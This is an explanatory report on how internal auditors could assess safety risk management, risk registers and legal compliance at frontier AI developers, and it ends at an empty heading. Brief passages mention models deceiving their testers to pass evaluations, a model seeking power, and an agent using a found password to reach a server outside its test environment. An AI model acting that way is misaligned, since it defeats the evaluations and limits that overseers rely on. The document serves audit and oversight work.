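# Internal Audit of Safety Risk Management and Risk Registers at Frontier AI Developers

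## Internal audit, safety frameworks and risk registers explained

Internal audit is a function within an organisation that evaluates for the board of directors whether the organisation's risk management, controls and governance are adequate and effective. Its staff are independent of the management they examine, and they report to the board, usually through its audit committee. The head of the function is called the chief audit executive. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) traces the discipline to the 1930s and describes it as standard in listed companies, financial firms and the public sector.

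Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The catastrophic risks they try to manage include help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously in harmful ways. An internal auditor assessing how well a developer manages these risks will usually begin with the public safety framework, which contains the developer's commitments, and the internal risk register, where management keeps a running account of each risk.

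### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for identifying, assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Most of its commitments are conditional. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer will have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) makes these commitments precise with two thresholds. One applies to a key risk indicator, a measurable sign of danger such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. The other applies to a key control indicator, a measurable sign of protection such as the success rate of the safeguards around a released model. When a model crosses the risk threshold, the safeguards must meet the control threshold. If they cannot, development stops until they can.

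Both thresholds depend on a risk tolerance, which is the level of risk the developer commits not to exceed. Campos and colleagues give the example of at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Experts can then work out what to measure, for instance by asking which hacking task a model would have to master to add ten percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company. Once a developer has set any two of the three quantities (the tolerance and the two thresholds), the third can be derived from them.

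Campos and colleagues examined the frameworks of 2023 and 2024 and found that no developer had set an explicit tolerance of this kind. A developer without one still accepts some level of risk, but outsiders can only guess at that level from the safeguards it chose, and an auditor has nothing to compare a risk rating with.

Frameworks also set out who makes decisions. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2024) notes that early frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included a commitment to pause development and deployment if safety measures fell short of a model's capabilities, and that OpenAI's allowed the board to overrule senior management. Because a pause would be extremely costly, the people who judge whether the safeguards are good enough have a strong incentive to find that they are, and Schuett worries that they might treat the commitments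 as boxes to tick.

### A risk register entry, field by field

A risk register is a maintained list of risks. Cybersecurity teams have long kept them, and the US standards institute NIST publishes guidance on building them for enterprise risk management (ERM). *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025) starts each entry with a threat scenario, its likelihood and its impact. *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) adds a priority and a response.

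The entry below is invented and concerns the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A state-backed group copies the weights of an unreleased model out of the training cluster and runs the model without safeguards |
| Risk owner | Head of information security |
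| Inherent rating | Likelihood 4 out of 5, impact 5 out of 5, score 20 |
| Controls relied on | Two people must approve any access to the weights; a daily limit on data leaving the cluster; an alarm on unusual copying |
| Residual rating | Likelihood 2 out of 5, impact 5 out of 5, score 10 |
| Planned action | Infrastructure lead to move the last research teams onto workstations that cannot store weights, by 30 September |
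| Status | Open |
| Reviews | Last review 1 June, next review 1 September |

The first field names a cause, an event and a consequence. Nobody could rate the risk if the field contained only "weight security", because that doesn't specify who is stealing what.

The risk owner is the named person answerable for managing the risk, but someone else may do the work. Praxis Framework's *Risk Register*, a guide for project managers, has a separate field for the "actionee", who carries out the response. Here the infrastructure lead is the actionee, so the owner reports to the board on work done by another team.

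A control is a measure meant to make a harm less likely or less severe. The entry's three controls are the two-person approval rule, the data limit and the alarm. Inherent risk is the risk without the controls, which in the example is the likelihood and impact of a theft from a cluster that has none of them. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the controls in place. Each score is likelihood multiplied by impact, so the entry's score falls from 4 × 5 = 20 to 2 × 5 = 10. Only the likelihood changes, because none of the controls makes a stolen model less dangerous.

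The drop from 20 to 10 thus rests entirely on someone's judgement that the three controls halve the likelihood score. Nobody has measured the 10. If the alarm has been off since April, the judgement is wrong, but the recorded score is still 10.

The last two fields cover closure and review dates. Under the Praxis guide, a team may close an entry when the probability or impact has greatly reduced and someone has accepted the remaining risk, when work has moved past the cause, or when the event has happened and the team has dealt with it. The review date shows when someone last assessed the risk. Gomez and colleagues give an illustrative register of five frontier AI risks, including weight theft by a state, and three of the five entries have no date of last assessment. An auditor would easily spot the missing dates, but a recorded date doesn't prove that anyone considered the risk carefully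 that day.

Auditors assess both the design effectiveness and the operating effectiveness of a control. Design effectiveness is whether the control would reduce the risk if staff carried it out as written. An approval rule that lets an engineer choose a direct subordinate as the second approver has a design fault, even if everyone follows it. Operating effectiveness is whether staff carried out the control during the audit period and whether it worked. A well-designed approval rule is not operating effectively if the logs for March show forty accesses to the model weights but only thirty-one second approvals.

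### The three lines and the part-time board

Several groups at a developer contribute to an entry like this one, and the usual scheme for dividing their duties is the Three Lines Model. It comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association. According to the IIA's *Statements of Position*, a revised version replaced the earlier paper on 8 July 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the revision keeps the core structure.

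The first line is the people who build and run things and manage the resulting risks. The second line is the risk specialists who support, monitor and challenge the first. Internal audit is the third line and gives the board independent assurance about the other two. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) sketches how this would look at an AI company. Research leads and product managers would sit in the first line, under executives such as the chief technology officer. A risk management team and the lawyers would form the second, with a chief risk officer accountable for the risk management process.

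The lines describe roles, and a department can have roles in more than one. Schuett puts the legal team in the first line if it is responsible for compliance and in the second if it only advises. Similarly, the head of information security in the invented entry has a first-line role because they own the risk, even though many companies think of security as a specialist function.

The IIA considers second-line staff part of management, whatever their reporting lines and however hard they challenge the first line. Internal auditors protect their independence by making no management decisions and not giving assurance on work for which they are, or recently were, responsible. An auditor who has just run the risk register for management therefore cannot give independent assurance on it.

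The board needs this third line because non-executive directors work part-time and learn about weight theft largely from the executives, who may pass on what they think the board wants to hear. Schuett describes this as a principal-agent problem, in which the board (the principal) is legally responsible for overseeing risk, while the executives (the agents) do the work and hold the information. Internal audit gives the board a second source of information. When the chief risk officer reports that the residual score for weight theft is 10, the chief audit executive tells the directors how far to trust that score.

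Schuett uses OpenAI as a cautionary case. In 2023, its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and several directors then had to resign. The directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information from them. Schuett rightly notes that much about the episode was not public and that it is hard to say what an internal audit function would have changed.

The model has critics. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it, yet Schuett could find no high-quality study of whether it helps organisations meet their risk objectives. One complaint is that it creates a false sense of security, because when several groups are in charge, each can assume that another is dealing with a problem. Another is that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. The board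 has the same information gap, and so will an internal auditor who works only from documents that management has selected.

AI researchers often use "internal audit" more loosely, for any audit by people inside the organisation. Schuett distinguishes this from the corporate function, which has a defined scope (the organisation's risk management), purpose (assurance to the board) and position (outside senior management). Researchers who attack their own company's model before release are auditing it in the loose sense, but if their report goes to the research lead, who can set it aside, the board may never hear of it. People outside the organisation can also do internal audit in the corporate sense, since a company can hire an outside firm for the work.

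### What the board receives

Auditors provide assurance, which is an evidence-based statement that an arrangement is adequate and effective. They do this by comparing the evidence they gather with audit criteria, the requirements that apply. For the invented entry, one criterion might be a rule in the developer's security policy requiring two people to approve every access to the model weights.

Assurance comes at two levels. Reasonable assurance, the higher level, requires enough suitable evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, such as a sample of accesses to model weights, each of which the auditor has traced to two genuine approvals. Limited assurance rests on less testing or less access, such as a reading of the policy and an interview with the risk owner. Gomez and colleagues hold that auditors should give only limited assurance when security rules keep technical evidence from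 them, and should explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions. A board that mistakes limited assurance for reasonable assurance has false assurance, meaning the evidence does not support its confidence that a risk is being managed.

### Four claims that sound like one

Suppose the head of information security shows the board the invented entry in June and reports that weight theft is under control. That report combines four claims: the register is up to date, the listed controls exist, the controls work, and the risk is acceptable. Each claim needs its own evidence, and much of an audit consists of making sure that evidence for one isn't treated as evidence for another.

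Auditors can most easily check whether the register is up to date. They compare the entry and its edit history with the review schedule and with recent events, such as a new cluster or a change of owner. But a register can be complete and current while nobody is reducing the risk, for example if the infrastructure lead puts the September deadline back every quarter and the risk owner records each new date. Conversely, a security team may run an excellent alarm that no one has recorded in the register.

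To establish that a control listed in the register exists, the auditor has to check the control itself. For example, the auditor might check whether the approval rule is switched on in the access system, or whether the alarm goes to a person who is on duty. Policies and system documents help, and so does watching someone log in.

To show that a control works, an auditor needs records of its use over months and preferably an attempt to defeat it. For example, the auditor might arrange a harmless bulk copy from the cluster and check whether the alarm sounds and anybody responds. The standard warning is the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax. Gomez and colleagues recount that the company had risk registers and incident-handling policies on file but left known vulnerabilities unpatched, which attackers exploited.

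Showing that controls work does not show that the risk is acceptable, because working controls can still leave too much risk. Two-person approval stops a lone insider but may do little against a state-backed group that breaks into the cluster underneath the approval system. A 2024 RAND report that Schuett cites suggested that frontier developers could not then defend themselves against advanced attackers. Evidence of acceptability therefore has to include a realistic estimate of what attackers can do and a limit on residual risk, set by someone with the authority to set it. In aviation, the regulator sets the limit. Campos and colleagues cite the US rule that catastrophic failures must occur less than once per billion flight hours. In the Three Lines Model, the board determines the organisation's appetite for risk. An internal auditor cannot accept the risk on the board's behalf, but can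 check whether the board ever set a limit for weight theft, whether a score of 10 falls within it, and whether the directors knew what that score was based on when they accepted it.

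## Setting up the audit: independence, staff, access and schedule

### Which developers have an internal audit function

Public evidence about internal audit at frontier AI developers is thin and comes mostly from their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven companies (OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere) scored 0% on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, with 50%, for stating that its framework falls under corporate procedures that include "independent internal audit". The researchers could not tell whether Microsoft's auditors assess AI risks and controls or only check that staff follow procedure.

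Anthropic scored 25% because it mentioned internal compliance reviews and independent validation of its risk assessments, though not an internal audit function. Google DeepMind and xAI scored 10%. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 25% in the study's overview but 10% in the detailed discussion. In the detailed discussion, the researchers object that G42 promises audits of compliance with its policy, which would not show whether the controls are effective. The researchers disclose that SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped write G42's framework.

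These scores rate only the text of each company's framework. A company with 0% may well have internal auditors it doesn't mention, especially if it is a large listed company like Amazon or Meta, and a company can score well on a promise it doesn't keep. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The scores also don't cover several newer documents. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the framework version that was scored, and Microsoft issued the current edition of its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). In May, OpenAI (2026) published an additional framework explaining how its practices fit Californian and EU rules.

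In 2024, Schuett concluded from public information that none of the frontier developers seemed to have an internal audit function. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* recommended that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and establish independent audit. According to the index, it was still unclear which body inside the company could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

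### What the stock exchanges require

Of the two big American stock exchanges, only the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) requires listed companies to have an internal audit function. Its purpose is to give management and the audit committee ongoing assessments of risk management and internal control, according to *NYSE IPO Companies Gain a Transition Period to Meet Internal Audit Requirements* (2013), a client note from the law firm Davis Polk. Companies that list through an initial public offering have a year to comply.

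Nasdaq once proposed a similar rule but withdrew it after companies objected, mainly to the cost. Davis Polk cites a report that 40% of Nasdaq companies worth between $75 million and $250 million had no internal audit function at the time. Nasdaq planned to try again, but thirteen years later, *Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026), a guide from another law firm, Weil, still has "Not addressed" in the Nasdaq column for internal audit.

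Anthropic has applied to list on Nasdaq, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. The listing won't require it to have internal auditors, though it may choose to. Anthropic also describes itself as a "controlled company", and Nasdaq doesn't require such companies to have a majority of independent directors, according to Weil. A trust whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic will generally elect most of its board. If internal auditors report to that board, their independence would depend partly on the trust.

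Even the NYSE rule leaves open what internal auditors should examine. They have traditionally concentrated on finance, so a developer could have a respectable audit department that never looks at the theft of model weights. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more relevant because it requires signatories to assign responsibility for assurance about systemic risk, but it lets them choose the form of that assurance.

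### What internal auditors would add

A developer already has people who test its models and defend its networks. Schuett argues that it also needs someone to check whether their methods are sound, and begins with capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous.

These tests can mislead. A developer may never test for a particular capability, so auditors would examine how it chooses its tests and ask the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, what other developers run. Laboratory results may not carry over to real use. Auditors could try to predict later results from early ones, which would help decision-makers judge how far to trust the results. The people who run the tests during training are often also building the model, and they have reasons to play down a worrying result. An auditor could sit in when they discuss the results and challenge their interpretation.

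Most tests also record only what a model does, so a model that could deceive its testers might pass. Schuett suggests that auditors with enough technical skill could test for deception themselves. Such testing is closer to research than to auditing, and few audit teams could do it. Auditors need less technical skill to challenge a biased reading of results, but they need more independence, which internal audit is supposed to have.

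Schuett would also have auditors interview staff to find out whether they treat the commitment to pause as a formality, and hire outside hackers to probe the developer's security. A less common suggestion is that internal audit could receive reports from whistleblowers. If an engineer sees signs that a model seeks power, and the research lead threatens to fire the engineer for saying so, the engineer could tell an internal auditor, who doesn't answer to the research lead and can go straight to the board. The sensitive details would stay inside the company.

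All of this assumes the Three Lines Model, which some critics think has too few lines. In 2015, Arndorfer and Minto proposed a fourth line for banks, made up of external auditors and supervisors. Schuett's version of the model already includes external assurance providers, which are more independent than internal audit. But this answers the criticism better for banks, whose supervisors have long experience of inspecting them. Schuett observes that hardly anyone provides assurance of internal governance at AI developers.

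Leech and Hanlon argued in 2016 for five lines, including the chief executive and the board, so that the people at the top would share responsibility for assurance. The IIA's current model already gives the board its own duties, such as setting the risk appetite, though directors can neglect a duty under any model. In reply to both critiques, Schuett quotes Davies and Zhivitskaya's judgement that no other risk management system has been articulated more carefully. Their judgement isn't evidence that companies using the model have fewer disasters. Schuett's more practical defence, in the earlier article on the three lines, is that assigning the roles can expose gaps in risk coverage that a developer would otherwise miss.

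### Models, systems or governance

A developer setting up an internal audit function must first choose what to examine. Gomez and colleagues divide possible audits into three levels.

A model-level audit examines the model and the safeguards on its behaviour. Auditors might check whether dangerous-capability tests reflect what the model can do, or whether its classifiers (filters that detect and block harmful outputs) still work under attack. Such an audit gives the most direct evidence of danger, but its findings go out of date fastest because attackers keep finding new ways round the safeguards. It also needs scarce specialists, can delay a release, and does not show whether someone could steal the model's weights.

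System-level audits cover the systems around a model, such as access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response. Auditors can use established methods from IT and cybersecurity, and their findings stay valid longer because infrastructure changes more slowly than attacks. Auditors can find out whether the monitoring team would notice a successful jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards), but not how often jailbreaks succeed.

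At the governance level, auditors examine who makes decisions and with what information. This is the cheapest and least disruptive kind of audit because it mostly involves reading documents and interviewing people, so a new audit team may be tempted to start there and go no further. But a committee can follow an excellent procedure and still approve a release by relying on a classifier that doesn't work.

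Gomez and colleagues rate a combination of all three as the most resilient option and the most expensive. A small audit team could keep the cost down by following a single release decision through every level. The team would check what the committee knew when it approved the release, whether the tests that informed it were sound, and whether the safeguards it relied on were running afterwards. This wouldn't cover everything, but it would show whether the levels work together.

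### Who does the work

The audit staff can be employees, outsiders or both. Employees know the systems and can follow a problem over several years. They also work within the developer's existing security arrangements, so sensitive material need not leave the company. However, people outside the company may find their audits less credible because the company is assessing itself. If the developer recruits auditors from its safety teams, they will need a cooling-off period before they audit anything they helped to design.

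An outside firm can start quickly, has tested audit methods and experience reporting to boards, and looks more independent. But it needs access to secrets that the developer may be unwilling to share, and it may miss places where practice differs from the paperwork. If the firm also sells consulting to the developer, it has a reason not to upset the client.

In a co-sourced function, an in-house chief audit executive controls the plan and the reports, and outside specialists join particular audits. The most sensitive evidence can stay with employees, as it largely did when the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. Co-sourcing requires more coordination, and it is sometimes unclear who is responsible for a finding. Gomez and colleagues favour this arrangement for its flexibility. A developer can also change the arrangement later. The British bank Monzo moved from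 a fully outsourced function in 2018 to a co-sourced one, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

None of these arrangements solves the shortage of skills. Schuett finds few candidates who know both AI and internal audit, and no established audit methods for frontier AI. The suggested solution is to train some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing, perhaps with AI tools to help them. Co-sourcing lets a developer hire the missing expertise, but the pool of specialists is small. METR, for example, has evaluated models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. A chief audit executive who hires specialists to review an evaluation should check that they didn't take part in it.

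Schuett worries most about capture, in which senior management gains informal influence over auditors who are formally independent. Executives may be able to do this without ordering anyone to drop a finding, just by leaving auditors out of a meeting or letting them see that difficult colleagues don't get promoted. Schuett proposes complementing internal audit with external auditors, independent red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and ethics boards. These help if they report to the board, but management can capture them too if executives choose them, pay them and receive their reports. So the audit committee should control the chief audit executive's appointment, pay and dismissal, and should meet that person without other executives present.

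### What the auditors need to see

Under professional standards, internal auditors should have unrestricted access to records, systems and people. At a frontier developer, that access creates a risk, because a thief could bribe or impersonate any auditor who can copy the model weights. Gomez and colleagues therefore sort the evidence into four kinds and ask why auditors need each one.

| Kind of information | Examples | What auditors cannot establish without it |
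|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, policies | Who is accountable for a decision, and how the board oversees it |
| Procedural | Operating procedures, system documentation, evaluation methods | Whether the design of a control is adequate |
| Operational | Interviews, walkthroughs, incident records | Whether staff carry out the control in practice |
| Technical | System logs, configurations, test results, model weights | Whether automated controls work, and how the model behaves |

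Each source of evidence adds to what an auditor can conclude about the two-person approval rule for access to model weights. The auditor learns from the policy that the rule exists. The written procedure might show that engineers are allowed to choose their own subordinates as second approvers. In interviews, staff might admit that they approve each other's requests without reading them. The logs might show accesses that no second person approved. If the developer withholds the logs, the auditor can still criticise the rule's design and report that staff approve requests unread, but won't find the accesses that lacked approval.

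Auditors can do some useful work without technical access. METR reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether someone could retrain its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to become dangerous. It made recommendations based on documents about the procedure, without handling the model. The review gave assurance about the method but not about what the model could do. Gomez and colleagues use the audits of Boeing's 737 MAX to show the danger of reviewing only procedures. Boeing had documented procedures, but the audits found that people systematically failed to follow them.

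When auditors need technical evidence, a developer can give them limited access instead of full access. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, access to the hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models for a limited time and at a limited rate. A developer can also set up a clean room, a closed computing environment with no outside network connection and no way of copying material out. Only technical specialists would enter it, while other auditors work from policies and minutes. The security team would log everything that happens in the room. The managers under audit should not have access to those logs, because they could use them to see what the auditors were looking for.

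### How often to audit

Scheduling means deciding separately how often to revise the audit plan and how often to audit each area on it. Revising the plan takes few resources, mostly the chief audit executive's time. The IIA requires a fresh risk assessment at least once a year, and its guidance recommends a review at least every quarter.

Risks can change a lot in a quarter. In August 2025, Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which humans using its model still closely directed the operations. In November, it disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI had done 80–90% of the work. Auditors following a plan written that summer could have been spending their days on the wrong areas by autumn.

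Auditors usually cover high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk areas every one to two years, and low-risk areas every two to three. This schedule suits board oversight and stable infrastructure but works badly for models. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major releases come about every 110 days, which means roughly three new models between annual audits.

Auditing the riskiest areas every three or six months would keep the evidence more current, but each audit can take several weeks, and the people who must answer the auditors' questions are often the ones doing the safety work. Gomez and colleagues would audit this often only in the fastest-changing areas and in the period after an incident or an unexpected jump in capability. For a sudden problem that the audit plan doesn't cover, such as a new class of jailbreak, they recommend a rapid review, which takes six to eight weeks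 and gives only limited assurance.

Continuous auditing replaces some of these visits with automatic tests. A script could compare every access to the model weights with the list of second approvals, and alert an auditor the same day if an approval was missing. Staff would have fewer audit requests to answer. But the script couldn't test whether the second approver had thought about the access request, and someone would have to check the script itself. Gomez and colleagues recommend the method mainly for system-level controls, and warn that it needs specialist skills, investment and secure handling of a lot of sensitive data.

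Internal audit will sometimes slow a developer down, whatever the schedule. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its risk assessment methods. If the board had then ordered those assessments repeated, the release might have slipped by weeks or months. Schuett argues that a delay can be in the developer's interest, and points to the $100 billion that Alphabet lost in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

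That example supports a narrower conclusion than Schuett draws from it. Investors punished Alphabet at once for an error that everyone could see. With a catastrophic risk, the harm may come much later and fall mostly on people outside the company, so self-interest gives a developer less reason to accept the delay. A board that wants the audits has to make sure there is enough time for them when a release date is close.

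IIA standards require the chief audit executive to coordinate with other assurance providers and to consider relying on their work. If an outside laboratory has just tested a classifier, internal auditors can review its methods before deciding whether to run their own test. Coordination also spares the board what Schuett calls "assurance fatigue" from receiving too many uncoordinated reports.

### From the risk register to the audit plan

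No audit team can examine everything, so most use risk-based planning, spending the most time where the residual risk is highest. Gomez and colleagues illustrate this approach with a risk from their sample register, in which outsiders use a model's hacking abilities to carry out a catastrophic cyberattack. The risk is rated 15, the joint highest in the register, and its rating is rising.

The auditors start by mapping the pathways from the model to the attack. They break each pathway into steps and mark the points where the developer could prevent the harm. It could discover the hacking ability in testing, decide against release, block harmful outputs, spot misuse after release, or contain an attack that has begun. From these points Gomez and colleagues derive five "auditable units", the parts of an organisation that a single audit can cover:

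- the evaluation of the model's hacking abilities
- the process for deciding on deployment
- the safety classifier
- monitoring after deployment
- incident response

Repeating this for every risk produces the audit universe, a list of everything the auditors could examine. Some units appear on several pathways. For example, incident response matters for cyberattacks and for stolen weights, so auditing it provides evidence about both.

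The chief audit executive then turns the inventory into a plan for approval by the board or a committee acting for it. The sample plan allots 100 days to auditing the evaluation of hacking abilities in the first quarter, 100 to the classifier in the second and 80 to incident response in the third. The evaluation comes first because it has the highest residual risk and because the rest depends on it. If the tests miss a hacking ability, nobody will know that the classifier has to block it. Incident response is included partly because nobody has tested it.

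Each line of the plan also lists the information the auditors will need. For the evaluation, this includes performance data, the written method and interviews with the evaluators. Managers can then raise objections to access before the audit begins, and the board can settle them. The board should also check what the plan leaves out. The sample plan sets aside no days for monitoring or the deployment decision, so its three audits would give directors no assurance about either.

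### Risks that the register leaves out

Risk-based planning becomes circular if the auditors take the list of risks from management's register. A risk that management has overlooked has no entry, so the auditors do not map a pathway for it or set aside days to audit it. At the end of the year they can truthfully report that they audited every high-rated risk, and the board may take this to mean that they covered every serious risk.

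Developers could easily overlook a risk. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on their commitments to search for previously unknown risks. Eight scored 0% and the other four scored 10%. Most of the companies monitored two to four kinds of risk, and few explained why they had left others out.

Ratings can mislead the planners in the same way. Suppose a developer's register contains the invented weight-theft entry, whose score falls from 20 to 10 once the controls are counted, and another risk with a residual score of 12. A plan based on residual scores would put weight theft second. But the 10 assumes that the controls work, which the audit is supposed to check. The more management overrates a control, the less likely the auditors are to test it. A chief audit executive can correct for this by also ranking risks by the drop from inherent to residual score, which shows how much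 each rating depends on controls. Weight theft, with a drop of ten points, would then move up the list.

To find risks missing from the register, auditors should draw up their own list before they open it. Gomez and colleagues suggest using past incidents, near misses, evaluation results, security assessments and regulatory guidance for the risk assessment. Suppose the incident records show that an AI agent found a password during a coding test and used it to reach a server outside the test environment. If the register has no entry for agents exceeding their permissions, the auditors have found a gap. They should report it to the risk team and include the controls on agents in their own audit plan without waiting for management to update the register.

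Much of this material also passes through management, since staff decide what to record as an incident. The auditors need some sources that management doesn't control, such as other developers' frameworks, outside researchers and whistleblowers. Comparing frameworks is an easy way to start. Google DeepMind, for example, was the only one of the twelve companies to cover all four risk areas that Stelling and colleagues suggested, so an auditor elsewhere could ask why their own company had left one out.

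The process for finding risks also belongs in the audit universe. Auditors would examine who can propose a new entry, who can refuse it and what happened to the proposals management rejected. They should repeat their comparison whenever they revise the plan, and reserve some days to follow up on what they find. The plan should go to the board for approval with a list of the risks the auditors considered but decided not to audit that year, and their reasons.

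## Turning laws and safety frameworks into audit tests

The criteria for auditing a frontier developer come from laws, from codes and standards the developer has agreed to follow, and from its own safety framework, which contains most of the detailed ones. The auditor has to collect them all and work out which ones can be checked against evidence.

### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, and a provider can show compliance by other means. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties by requesting information, obtaining access to models or recalling them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).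 Under the AI Act, it can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Commitment 8 of the Code requires signatories to define four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk, the Code's term for large-scale harms specific to the most capable models. The Code presumes that a company has done so if it divides them like this:

- **Oversight** belongs to a board committee or another independent body.
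- **Ownership** belongs to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research.
- **Support and monitoring** belongs to an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance** belongs to someone such as a chief audit executive, who has the support of an internal audit function or its equivalent and tells the board whether the company's arrangements are adequate.

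This is close to the Three Lines Model. An auditor can test much of it from organisation charts and job descriptions, for instance by checking whether the executive who monitors risk is also responsible for a product. The duty of assurance goes further because it covers whether risk management is adequate. If an audit department only checks whether staff follow the framework, nobody is giving the board the assurance the Code describes.

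### State laws in the US

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The duty to comply matters most to an auditor, because a company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, even if no other law forbids what it did.

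SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. For each public claim of compliance, an internal auditor can check what evidence the writer had when making it. The company must also give staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents an anonymous way to report dangers internally. It must send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and show the reports and responses to officers and directors at least every quarter. An auditor can check whether the company met these deadlines.

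The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed its final amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. The act repeats much of California's SB 53 but requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while SB 53 requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. A statement of principles about protecting model weights might therefore be enough for California, but an auditor preparing for New York should look for actual procedures and thresholds.

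The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also requires independent audits, which neither of the other states does. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to report whether it has "substantially complied" with the law's framework and transparency duties. The auditor must also describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Other parts of the law start a year earlier, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

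| Text | Applies from | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code and AI Act | Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
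| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The laws also differ on which events must be reported. The Code requires a provider to report the theft of model weights within five days of learning that its model was involved. The three state laws list weight theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. An auditor who tests incident reporting therefore needs a separate list of reportable events for each jurisdiction.

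### Standards for auditors and management systems

The IIA's 2024 *Global Internal Audit Standards* require internal auditors to check whether the board and senior management have set adequate criteria for judging the activity under audit. If the criteria are adequate, the auditors must use them. If not, they must identify suitable criteria in discussion with the board or management. So an auditor faced with a vague safety framework shouldn't invent a standard alone or abandon the test.

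ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for the policies and processes an organisation uses to manage its AI work. Clause 9.2 requires internal audits at planned intervals to establish whether the management system meets the organisation's own requirements and the standard's, and whether it works in practice. The auditors must be impartial and report to the relevant managers, so an audit could satisfy the clause without reaching the board.

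ISO 42001 binds only organisations that adopt it. OpenAI describes its approach to risk as "informed by" several standards, including this one. That wording doesn't commit the company to clause 9.2 or any other clause, so an auditor would have to check whether OpenAI has made a firmer commitment elsewhere.

### Required processes and required results

Most of these duties require the developer to follow a process, such as publishing a document, assessing a risk, appointing someone or reporting by a deadline. The evidence is usually a dated record, and two auditors will generally agree on whether the developer complied. Duties to achieve a result are harder to audit because a record of effort doesn't prove that the effort succeeded.

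The Code requires both processes and results. For example, signatories must assess their framework at least every 12 months, which is a process, and have safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which is a result. Test reports don't meet the safeguard requirement if a capable attacker can still get past the safeguards.

Under the Code, a provider may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must first take measures to make sure that they are and will remain so. An auditor can easily check that the determination came before the release. But the provider makes that determination using criteria it wrote itself, so a favourable determination is weak evidence that the risks are acceptable. The auditor also has to examine the reasoning, including the safety margin, which the Code requires to allow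 for tests that underestimated the model and for safeguards that someone might get round.

The Code describes the required security result in unusual detail. Signatories must set a security goal that covers, among others, outside attackers who don't work for a state. The glossary compares these attackers to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, up to €1 million and existing attack infrastructure, but no initial access to the company. If a developer's evidence is a test in which two hackers failed to break in over a fortnight, an auditor can point out that the test was far weaker than the attack the defences are supposed to withstand.

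None of the three state laws sets a level of acceptable risk, but they can make a result enforceable if a developer promises it. The framework OpenAI has designated under SB 53 rules out deploying a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce it sufficiently. Releasing a model in breach of that promise could lead to a penalty in California. The breach would be difficult to prove, because OpenAI gives no figure for acceptable risk and describes deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold as partly "a holistic judgment".

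### Compliance and adequacy

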